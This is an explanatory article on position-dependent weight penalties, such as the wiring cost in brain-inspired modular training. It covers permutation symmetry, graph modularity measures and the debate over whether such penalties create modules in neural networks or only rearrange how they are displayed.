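# Position-dependent weight penalties and modularity in neural networks

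## Neuron order, weight penalties and modules

A position-dependent weight penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective whose value depends on each neuron's position. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the network's weights, until a loss that measures the network's errors is small. Engineers usually add a penalty to that loss to keep the weights small or drive many of them to zero, and the common penalties depend only on the sizes of the weights. A position-dependent penalty also requires coordinates for every neuron in an imagined space, so that long connections can be penalized more than short ones. This is modeled on the brain, where a longer axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signal) uses more energy and volume and delays the signal.

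Interest in such penalties comes mostly from the hope of making networks modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, conjectured that artificial networks lack the modular structure of brains because neither their loss nor their usual penalties depend on the order of the neurons in a layer. Their training method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), uses a penalty that does. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that a modular network should be easier to understand, since an analyst could inspect the parts separately and then combine the results. However, the order of the neurons in a hidden layer does not affect what the network computes, so it is not obvious why a penalty that depends on order should change anything except the network's diagram.

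### Reordering a hidden layer

The networks in question arrange their neurons in layers. Layer 0 holds the inputs, say the pixels of an image, and the last layer holds the outputs. The neurons in between are hidden neurons. Each one multiplies the values of the layer below by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With hₗ for the list of values in layer l, the whole layer is

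hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Neuron i's incoming weights are row i of the weight matrix Wₗ, and its outgoing weights are column i of the next matrix, Wₗ₊₁.

If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weight rows, their biases and their columns in the next weight matrix, each neuron in the layer above still adds up the same products, in a different order, and gets the same sum. This is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

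A permutation matrix P expresses any reordering as a multiplication. It has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and its transpose Pᵀ undoes it, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. To reorder every layer at once, replace the weights and biases by

W′ₗ = PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ and b′ₗ = Pₗbₗ

The factor on the left moves the rows, and the factor on the right moves the columns to match the new order of the layer below. The proof goes one layer at a time. If the layer below already delivers its old values in the new order, Pₗ₋₁hₗ₋₁, then layer l computes

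σ(PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀPₗ₋₁hₗ₋₁ + Pₗbₗ) = σ(Pₗ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ)) = Pₗhₗ

The last step works because σ acts on each entry separately. Every hidden layer therefore has the same activations as before, but in a new order. As long as the order of the output layer stays the same, the network's output is unchanged for every input.

This argument keeps the input and output neurons in order (the first and last P are identity matrices), because each stands for something in particular, such as a certain pixel. For the same reason, *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) treats reordering only the hidden neurons as the standard case. Reordering the inputs and outputs as well requires the stronger assumption that they have no order either. Liu and colleagues do reorder inputs and outputs by default, though not the pixels of images. This is harmless if one reorders the columns of the dataset in the same way;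 otherwise, the network computes a different function.

A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, and the total for a network is the product over its layers. Ainsworth and colleagues give 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For comparison, an upper estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². Only the random seed determines which ordering a training run arrives at. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the widely used schemes for drawing the starting weights favour no ordering, and because reordering the neurons before gradient-based training reorders the trained network in the same way. Neurons at the same position in two different runs therefore have no particular relation to each other.

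### Penalties with and without positions

A weight penalty is permutation-invariant if the replacement above never changes its value. Four familiar penalties qualify:

- **L1**, the sum of the absolute values of the weights: the reordered matrices contain the same entries in other places, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.
- **L2**, the sum of the squared weights: the same argument applies to the squares.
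- **The nuclear norm**, the sum of a matrix's singular values: permutation matrices are orthogonal, and multiplication by an orthogonal matrix on either side leaves the singular values as they were.
- **A group penalty**, the sum over neurons of the length √(Σⱼwᵢⱼ²) of each neuron's row of weights: reordering shuffles the entries within each row, which keeps its length, and then shuffles the rows, which keeps the sum.

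With any of these in place, the whole training objective has the same symmetry as the network. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) states that in a fully connected network, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the adjacent layers, exchanging any two neurons in the same hidden layer leaves the objective unchanged.

L1 and L2 penalties can still differ between networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this positive-scaling symmetry and discusses it alongside permutation symmetry. This rescaling generally changes the L1 and L2 penalties, so ordinary training with either one already favors some equivalent networks over others.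 A position-dependent penalty differs only in that it also favors some neuron orderings over others.

The position-dependent penalty at issue here is the wiring cost: the sum over connections of the weight's magnitude times the distance between the two neurons. In the version of Liu and colleagues, the neurons of a layer sit at equal intervals along a horizontal line of length A, and a vertical gap v separates one layer from the next. Distance is the horizontal offset plus the gap. For weights wᵢⱼ that run from a neuron at horizontal position xⱼ to one at xᵢ, this gives

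wiring cost = Σ |wᵢⱼ| (|xᵢ − xⱼ| + v) = Σ |wᵢⱼ| |xᵢ − xⱼ| + v Σ |wᵢⱼ|

The final term is L1 times the gap, and reordering the neurons does not change it. Liu and colleagues also penalize the biases, again in a way that ignores order. Only the horizontal term depends on order. If A = 0, all the neurons in a layer share one position, so that term vanishes and leaves ordinary L1. With straight-line distance, the formula does not split into separate terms this way, but order still matters whenever A is above zero.

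A swap changes the horizontal term because the weights move and the positions do not. Let neuron r at position p trade places with neuron s at position q, and write rⱼ and sⱼ for the weights they receive from the neuron at xⱼ. The cost of the incoming connections changes by

Σⱼ (|rⱼ| − |sⱼ|) (|q − xⱼ| − |p − xⱼ|)

and the outgoing connections add a sum of the same form. If the two neurons have weights of equal magnitude throughout, the change is zero. Otherwise it generally is not, and the wiring cost fails the test of invariance. Nothing in this argument requires the coefficients to be distances. A fixed table of random multipliers that differ from neuron to neuron would make L1 position-dependent just as well.

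### Measuring modules on the graph

A module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. To measure this, Filan and colleagues turn the network into a graph whose vertices are neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. The weight of an edge, Aᵢⱼ, is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The graph omits signs and biases. The degree of a vertex is the sum of its edge weights, kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

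One might simply add up the weight of the edges that run between groups and call a division good if the total is low. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, points out why this fails: anyone can bring the total to zero by putting every vertex in a single group. He asks instead whether the groups contain more edges than chance would put there. His standard of chance is a random network in which each vertex keeps its expected degree and edges otherwise fall anywhere. Between vertices i and j such a network has an expected weight of kᵢkⱼ/2m, where m is the total weight of all edges. Newman modularity is the actual weight inside groups minus this expected weight, as a share of the total:

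Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the group of vertex i, and δ is 1 when both vertices belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form, which *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives for unweighted graphs, is easier to work out by hand:

Q = Σ over groups [w/m − (d/2m)²]

with w for the weight inside a group and d for the sum of its degrees. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, showed that the formula carries over from counts of edges to weights without change. He assumed that no weight is negative, hence the absolute values. A division no better than chance scores 0, values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good one, and the ceiling is 1.

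Newman's random network can contain edges between two neurons of the same layer, which a layered network never has. He notes that other random networks could serve as the baseline. One that respects the layers gives the same expected value for a group that holds the same share of the weight in every layer, but generally a different value for a group whose share varies between layers. For these uneven groups, Q is somewhat too low in a network with a single layer of connections, as in the example below, and can be too low or too high in deeper networks.

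Filan and colleagues use a different measure, the normalized cut or n-cut, which they take from Shi and Malik (2000). For each group X, divide the weight of the edges that leave it by the sum of its degrees, vol(X), and add up the results:

n-cut = Σ over groups W(X, rest)/vol(X)

A low n-cut means clear groups. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the scale depends on the number of groups. It also depends on convention, as *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) multiplies the sum by ½. Filan and colleagues divide their networks into 12 groups. In a graph with no structure, each of 12 equal groups would send about eleven twelfths of its weight outside, for an n-cut near 11. The fully connected networks they examined scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. A few nearly disconnected neurons can pull the n-cut towards zero even when most of the network has no clear groups. Filan and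 colleagues occasionally found this in networks with an L2 penalty and retrained them.

Both formulas score one division of a network. Scoring the network itself requires finding the best division, but there are far too many to try them all, so researchers use approximate searches.

Neither Q nor n-cut depends on the order of the neurons within a layer. Reordering them leaves every edge attached to the same two neurons, with the same weight. Any division of the neurons into groups therefore keeps its score, provided that each neuron stays in its group, and the best possible score is also unchanged. Rescaling the weights, however, can change both measures even when the network's function stays the same. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones preserves the function but changes the edge weights in the graph. A rise in Q is therefore only indirect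 evidence about what the network computes, because Q is calculated from the weights.

### Four inputs and four hidden neurons

A small layer shows how much these quantities can diverge. It has four inputs at positions 0 to 3 and, above them, four hidden neurons, a, b, c and d, at the same positions. Inputs 0 and 1 each connect to both a and b, and inputs 2 and 3 each connect to both c and d. All eight weights are 1, and there are no other connections.

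Suppose the hidden neurons are in the order a, c, b, d. Neuron a, at position 0, has connections of horizontal length 0 and 1. Neuron c, at position 1, connects to inputs 2 and 3, at lengths 1 and 2. Neuron b, at position 2, connects to inputs 0 and 1, at lengths 2 and 1. Neuron d, at position 3, has connections of length 1 and 0. The horizontal wiring cost is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping b and c gives every hidden neuron one connection of length 0 and one of length 1, which reduces the cost to 4.

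L1 and the total edge weight m are both 8 in both orders. The groups {0, 1, a, b} and {2, 3, c, d} each contain edges with a total weight of 4 and have degrees that add up to 8, so Q = 2 × [4/8 − (8/16)²] = 0.5 in both orders. The n-cut is also the same in both orders, at 0, because no edge runs between the groups.

If groups are defined by location, as people do when they look at a diagram, their Q depends on the order of the neurons, even though the formula for Q does not. A group defined this way is a spatial module. Here the neurons at positions 0 and 1 form the left half, and the others form the right half. In the order a, c, b, d, the left half contains inputs 0 and 1 and neurons a and c. Half of the total weight crosses the middle, and Q for the two halves is 0, the value expected by chance. After the swap, the halves coincide with the modules, and Q for the halves is 0.5.

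Since a and b have the same incoming weights, as do c and d, the layer's 4! = 24 orderings differ only in which positions the pair a, b occupies:

| Positions of a and b | Number of orderings | Horizontal wiring cost | L1 | Q, actual modules | Q, left and right halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 3, or 1 and 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
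| 1 and 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The lowest value, 4, is this layer's minimum wiring cost over all orderings. With only 24 orderings, it can be found by listing them all, but larger layers need a search. In the bottom row, the cost is four times as high and the halves get the worst possible score, but the graph has the same two separate modules as in the top row.

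Neuron order makes no difference in a fully connected 4 by 4 layer in which all 16 weights are 1. Every hidden neuron has the same weights, so the horizontal cost is 20 in every order. The layer also has no modules. A group of s inputs and t hidden neurons contributes −(s − t)²/64 to Q, so no division of the layer scores above 0. Only a change in the weights can lower the cost at a given spacing. Deleting the eight connections between the left and right halves lowers the cost from 20 to 4, raises Q to 0.5, and produces the two-module layer in its best order. L1 falls from 16 to 8, as it would if any other eight connections were deleted, whereas the wiring cost falls further when the deleted connections are longer.

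But the long connections are not always the ones between modules. Suppose we start again from the full layer and keep the four connections of length 0 plus four of length 1: from input 0 to hidden position 1, from input 1 to position 0, from input 2 to position 1 and from input 3 to position 2. This layer also has eight weights of 1 and a horizontal cost of 4, but all its neurons are connected, and Q for the two halves is about 0.37. Its wiring cost is the same as that of the layer with two separate modules, so any preference for separation would have to come from something else, most plausibly the task.

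In the sparse four-neuron layer, the modules were already in the weights, and the swap changed only where they appeared. During training, however, the weights keep changing after a swap. The wiring cost pulls each weight towards zero with a force proportional to the length of its connection, so even a swap that has no effect on the output changes which weights shrink fastest in later steps. If a network has visible clusters at the end of training, the swaps may therefore have revealed modules, created them, or only changed where they appeared.

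## The case that wiring costs create modules

Liu and colleagues draw on the brain to argue that a wiring cost creates modules that ordinary training would not have produced. They tested this idea on small layered networks in 2023, and a follow-up study the same year extended it to recurrent networks.

### The argument from brains

Long axons take more material and energy, so a brain benefits from keeping neurons that exchange many signals close together and from omitting distant connections that contribute little. An artificial network normally has no such incentive, because any penalty on a connection is the same wherever its two neurons sit. If Liu and colleagues are right that this difference explains why brains are more modular, penalizing long connections should be enough to produce modules, even when nobody knows in advance how the task divides. Most earlier methods required that knowledge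 because they built the modules in from the start.

Studies of connectomes, the wiring maps of nervous systems, partly support the premise. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required* (2024) modelled connectomes as random networks with realistic total wiring length and numbers of connections per neuron. The fit, especially for the mouse, suggested that a limit on total length might be an important influence on brain structure. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* compared the modules of mouse and fly brains with those of artificial lattices in which shorter pathways have stronger weights. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the lattices scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, while the study's benchmark models reached 0.84 for both. The lattices did best on outlying modules such as the brainstem and worst where modules intertwine.

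Real brains also use more wire than they need. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, a computer search rearranged the areas of the macaque cortex while keeping all their connections, and cut the total wiring length by up to 32%. Wiring cost is also only one of several possible explanations for modules. For the worm *C. elegans*, *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* also lists efficient signalling, the developmental lineage of the neurons, and circuits for particular behaviours.

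Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, make the argument more general by describing several facts of biology as constraints that break symmetries of neural networks. Limits on energy break the freedom to rescale neurons. Non-negative firing rates break the freedom to mix variables arbitrarily across neurons. Wiring length breaks permutation symmetry and encourages neurons that respond to similar things to cluster together. Artificial networks with such a constraint develop realistic maps of the visual system.

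This supports Liu and colleagues on spatial grouping, but it implies a smaller role for the wiring cost in specialization. If two neurons must represent two independent variables, and their activity uses energy and cannot be negative, the code that uses the least energy gives each neuron one variable. Whittington and Dorrell call this modularity, and neither constraint depends on a neuron's position. Their term describes what single neurons encode, whereas a module here is a group of strongly connected neurons, so both accounts can be true. On Whittington and Dorrell's account, however, neurons could specialize without any wiring cost, which would then group them in space.

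### The BIMT penalty

BIMT turns the argument from brains into a training objective. It adds the wiring cost defined earlier, and a charge on the biases b, to the prediction loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ (wiring cost + v Σ |b|)

The factor λ sets the strength of the whole penalty relative to the network's errors. As before, A is the width of a layer and v is the vertical gap between layers. Setting A = 0 gives plain L1.

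Only two of the three settings are independent. Multiplying A and v by ten and dividing λ by ten doesn't change the objective, so the important quantity is the ratio of A to v. In the experiments on formulas, Liu and colleagues chose A = 2 and v = 0.1. A connection from one end of a layer to the opposite end of the next then has a penalty of about 2.1 per unit of weight, 21 times the 0.1 for a vertical connection, so the objective strongly favors short connections.

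At a minimum of the training objective, the penalty's pull on a nonzero weight towards zero equals the rate at which a larger weight would reduce the prediction loss. In BIMT, this pull is λ times the connection's length. If a larger weight would reduce the loss more slowly than that, the weight stays at zero. This threshold is the same for every connection under L1 but rises with length under BIMT, so a longer connection keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the loss at a higher rate.

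In a layer laid out along a line, each neuron has only a few close neighbours. A large, fully connected group, like the full 4 by 4 layer above, therefore has a high wiring cost however its neurons are ordered, and training can lower that cost only by weakening connections. Whether the short connections that remain form separate groups depends on the task.

BIMT also swaps neurons during training when this lowers the wiring cost, because gradient descent alone can leave a useful neuron far from the neurons it connects to.

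### Three formulas

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on formulas whose structure they knew. They drew each input at random between −1 and 1 and trained fully connected networks for 20,000 steps, with λ ten times higher in the middle 10,000 than at the start and end. Each formula had a different kind of structure:

- **Independence.** One output was x₂² + sin(πx₄) and the other (x₁ + x₃)³, so the outputs had no inputs in common. The trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each output.
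- **Shared features.** The three outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One hidden layer had only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares.
- **Composition.** The output was the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer, a single neuron remained active, and its activation closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

The networks were sparse enough to write out by hand. The first network computes the square of an input x as roughly −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ is the smooth activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This expression gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, while the true value is 1 at both.

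Only the first formula has two parts that could separate completely, and it produced the clearest modules. In the other two networks, useful intermediate quantities ended up in single neurons. That helps an analyst, but it is closer to sparsity than to modularity, because later neurons in both networks combine everything.

The method cost some accuracy, which Liu and colleagues reported for all their tasks:

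| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared features | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Composition | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two interleaved classes of points | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from examples, in a transformer | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
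| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They describe the drop as modest in the cases where there is one. That is fair for classification, but the loss on the composition formula rose about elevenfold, though it remained small in absolute terms.

The table has no figures for plain L1, so it does not show how much performance is lost to sparsity and how much to short connections. Another regression, with outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, does include that comparison. BIMT produced a network with two parallel modules and a lower test loss than L1 alone. When Liu and colleagues deleted weights in order of size, smallest first, the BIMT network also had a better trade-off between error and the number of weights kept. Neither the test loss nor the number of weights depends on neuron order, so the wiring cost did change the solution here, though this is a single toy problem.

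### Growing Brains

The fullest test of the argument from brains uses a recurrent network, whose hidden neurons feed their values back to one another at each time step. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 by 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple cognitive tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The tasks draw on a shared set of smaller computations, so a good solution could have clusters of neurons that each perform one computation for several tasks.

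Training applied an ordinary L1 penalty to all the weights and biases, and an additional penalty to the recurrent weights of A times their length, with A = 1. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, a shorter account of the experiment by the same group, defines the length as the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two neurons, divided by 20. The longer paper prints the divisor as 20², which would make the longest possible connection 0.095. But it also reports a cluster of fairly strong connections at a distance of 0.6, so 20 must be right. The total penalty per unit of weight is then 1.05 for a connection between adjacent neurons and 2.9 for one between opposite corners. The penalty increases much less with distance than it did in the formula experiments.

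After training, about 100 neurons were still important, mostly in the middle of the grid. Most strong connections were short. Liu, Khona and colleagues suggest that the longer ones at distance 0.6 probably link modules.

They grouped the neurons by function using task variance, a measure that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a typical procedure, which starts by calculating how much each neuron's activity varies across the trials of each task. Dividing a neuron's values by the largest of them gives a profile of the tasks in which it takes part. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar profiles, without using their positions or weights.

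In the BIMT network, the resulting clusters formed visible patches on the grid. The share of isolated neurons, which have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and the average spatial size of the clusters both quantify this. Low values of either mean that neurons with similar functions sit together.

For comparison, Liu, Khona and colleagues shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and calculated both measures each time. The BIMT network scored far lower than its shuffled versions. A network with plain L1 and one with no penalty each scored within the range of its own shuffled versions.

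A network can solve the 20 tasks even if each hidden neuron connects only to itself, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. They therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks that need connections among several neurons, this time with the hidden neurons along a line. The BIMT network again differed clearly from its shuffled versions, as did a network they trained on the original 20 tasks with its hidden neurons along a line.

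### What the neuron shuffles can show

The result for L1 was almost certain before training began. Ordinary training favours no neuron order, so an L1 network's neurons are already in random order, like those of its shuffled copies. Its score will therefore fall in the middle 95% of the histogram about 95% of the time, whatever its connections look like.

An L1 network with 100 active neurons in ten functional clusters of ten, and no connections between clusters, would be almost as modular as possible. If its neurons were placed at random on a 10 by 10 grid, a neuron away from the edge would have about a 45% chance of being isolated, meaning that none of its eight neighbours belongs to its cluster. The network would score like any of its shuffles, and its map would look like noise. Rearranging the same neurons so that each cluster fills a 2 by 5 block would reduce the share of isolated neurons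 to zero without changing any weights.

Liu, Khona and colleagues recognize that the cause is permutation symmetry, which means that ordinary training does not favor any particular spatial arrangement of neurons. Their L1 comparison confirms that the shuffle test works as it should, but it doesn't show whether the L1 network contains modules.

The BIMT half of the test is more informative. The wiring cost contains no information about tasks, yet neurons with similar task profiles ended up near each other. So neurons that take part in the same tasks must tend to connect to each other. But the same could be true of the L1 network, in which case BIMT's swaps would only have made the pattern visible.

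*Growing Brains* also plots error against sparsity, with mixed results. On the grid, BIMT achieved a better trade-off than L1 on both measures of sparsity. The first measure, the total length of the connections in use, puts L1 at a disadvantage, because reordering an L1 network's neurons would shorten its wiring without changing its errors. The second is the number of active neurons, which reordering can't affect, so BIMT's lead on it is evidence that the length penalty produced a different, sparser network. But with the neurons along a line, BIMT and L1 had similar trade-offs on both the 20-task and 84-task sets.

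### The missing control

A fairer comparison would train the L1 network as usual, then search for the neuron order with the lowest wiring cost before calculating the spatial measures. The search would have to be approximate, like the one that rearranged the macaque cortex, because there are about 10⁸⁶⁸ ways to order 400 neurons. The BIMT network should go through the same search, and the two networks should have similar errors and similar numbers of active neurons. If the reordered L1 network has equally compact clusters, BIMT has produced a better layout of a structure that L1 also finds. If its clusters remain scattered, the wiring cost has changed which neurons connect.

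No study up to October 2026 appears to have run this control in full. Liu and colleagues trained one network on the regression with two products using L1 and neuron swaps, but no length penalty in its training loss. Swapping neurons changes neither the predictions nor the L1 penalty, so that network should be equivalent to an L1 network whose neurons were reordered after training. They found it reasonably interpretable, though less so than the BIMT network, and judged this mainly by eye.

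In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) adapted BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They trained small networks to move through grid worlds with obstacles or keys, using a penalty that grows with the logarithm of weight times distance. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. When the modules appeared, the average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the world with keys.

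Soligo and colleagues then removed the distance weighting and the neuron swaps separately. Their example networks look most modular with both in place. They also used two measures that ignore neuron order, and compared networks that earned similar rewards:

- **Isolation** is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. Both distance weighting and swaps raised it, but the benefit shrank as the penalty grew stronger. Soligo and colleagues expect that strong sparsity separates the pathways anyway.
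- **Alignment** is the agreement between groups based on weights and groups based on which neurons are active together. Distance weighting raised it, increasingly so under stronger penalties. Swaps did not.

The alignment result is some of the best evidence that wiring costs create modules, because rearranging neurons cannot produce it. It comes from networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo and colleagues did not measure how compact the modules are in a network trained without distance weighting after its neurons are reordered, so they did not answer the question that *Growing Brains* leaves open.

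In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, a study that models the brain's maps, Doshi and Konkle (2023) tried something similar to the missing control. They fitted a smooth map to the representations of an already trained vision network. Regions selective for faces and for scenes appeared on the map, as they do in the brain, although no wiring cost had shaped the network. This is only an analogy, because the map arranges the network's representations rather than its neurons, but it shows that convincing spatial regions can come from layout alone.

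*TopoNets* (2025) objects that adding a layout after training leaves the representations unchanged, and so cannot bring functional benefits such as lower dimensionality. To get those benefits, its training loss includes a spatial term from the start. *Topoformer* (2025) is a language model with a spatial layout. Its match with human brain recordings did not depend on that layout, but the layout made it possible to show the match as a picture.

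### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies tested wiring costs in other kinds of network. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. A pulse's travel time equals the distance between the two neurons, and training adjusts the neurons' coordinates along with their weights. The networks were trained to recognize spoken digits, and each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

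With a distance-weighted L1 penalty, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger. With ordinary L1, it peaked at a weaker penalty, whether or not the neurons had coordinates. The modularity measure is computed from the connections, so a neater layout of the neurons cannot explain the difference. But at the strongest setting, deleting all the recurrent connections in the ordinary L1 networks did not reduce accuracy, so the gap there is partly a comparison with connections that no longer do anything.

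Mészáros and colleagues also compared each network's wiring cost with the lowest possible cost. They found that minimum by rearranging individual weights, which destroys the connection graph, so this comparison does not provide the missing control either.

Other studies examine how well wiring costs reproduce real nervous systems. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, found that networks trained with a wiring cost can match the distribution of connection lengths in *C. elegans* and the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*, especially when the networks perform their tasks well. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) gives the units of an seRNN, a recurrent network trained with a penalty on long connections, the coordinates of real cortical neurons instead of positions on a grid.

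*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with visual, auditory and higher cognitive units on one continuous sheet. Brain-like clusters formed in all three systems. However, the training objective rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, as an easily computed stand-in for short wiring, instead of penalising connections. Because this directly encourages clusters of similar units, their appearance is weaker evidence that wiring costs create modules than it would be under a true wiring cost.

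At least one other kind of penalty also produces modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) derives a penalty from the effects of random noise in neurons' activity, and this penalty does not depend on the length of connections. Networks trained with it developed modular solutions when they had enough training data. If this holds up, modules do not require a wiring cost, and the lack of one cannot be the whole reason ordinary networks have so few.

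### Charging for length without fixing the order

The conjecture of Liu and colleagues combines two ideas, that longer connections should be penalized more and that the objective should depend on neuron order. Length can be penalized without regard to order, as in older work that evolved tiny networks by mutation and selection. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) fixes the positions of the inputs and outputs, moves every hidden neuron to the spot that minimizes the network's total penalty, and then sums the squared lengths of the connections. This penalty is permutation-invariant, meaning that reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change it, but it is still larger for a tangled network than for one whose connections can all be short.

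Learned coordinates have a similar effect. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), each neuron has its own trainable coordinates, and a connection is active only if its two neurons are within a set radius of each other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights and coordinates, changes nothing, and the same is true of the hidden neurons in the spiking networks of Mészáros and colleagues. These networks became more modular under a distance penalty even though their training objective did not depend on neuron order. This suggests that the distance penalty produces the modularity, and that BIMT's dependence on neuron order comes from fixing the positions in advance.

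## The case that neuron order is only a label

Reordering a network's hidden neurons can change its wiring cost, but not its function or its graph. If neuron order is only a label, that change in cost reflects how the neurons are listed, not a difference in the network. Modules would then have to be defined without coordinates, so that they stay the same in every order. Measures of modularity, and penalties that encourage it, would not need coordinates either.

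One reply to the argument from brains is that physical distance cannot be the only source of modularity, because much software is modular even though nothing in a program depends on where its functions sit in memory. A linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, can reorder the functions without changing what the program does. Programmers divide their code into parts that exchange little information so that they can change or reuse one part without disturbing the rest. Programmers want modules, though, whereas training only lowers a loss, so the comparison is limited.

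### Finding groups without coordinates

Researchers were grouping neurons without coordinates well before BIMT. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden neuron by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs, and groups neurons with similar correlations in a tree. Filan and colleagues group neurons using only the weights, so they need no data.

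Their search for the division with the lowest n-cut is called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix A of edge weights and the diagonal matrix D of the neurons' degrees, and forms the normalized Laplacian:

L = D⁻¹(D − A)

The next step is to calculate the 12 eigenvectors of L with the lowest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, so together they give every neuron 12 coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into 12 groups. This method also places neurons in a space, but it calculates their positions from the connections, so reordering the neurons only reorders the list of positions.

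Dividing the resulting n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones will have some groups by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with 50 shuffled copies, made by randomly rearranging the entries of every weight matrix. The copies have the same weights in each layer but a different graph. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies about one time in 51.

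The neuron shuffles in *Growing Brains* would be useless here, because they leave the n-cut exactly as it was. A weight shuffle tests whether the graph has more modular structure than its weights alone would produce. (For a network with a wiring cost, a fair baseline would also have to allow for distance.)

### Modules from ordinary training

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They compared several kinds of training. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons at each step. Pruning gradually deletes the smallest weights, in this case until 90% are gone. These are the results for MNIST, with five networks per row:

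| Training | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No penalty | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

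Without L1 or L2, every network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and the results for Fashion-MNIST were the same. So ordinary training produces some modular structure without a position-dependent penalty, but not much. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70% of an average group's connection weight goes to neurons outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffles and 86% in an untrained network. An earlier account of this research, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. It also calls the effect of dropout surprising, since dropout might be expected to make each neuron rely on many others.

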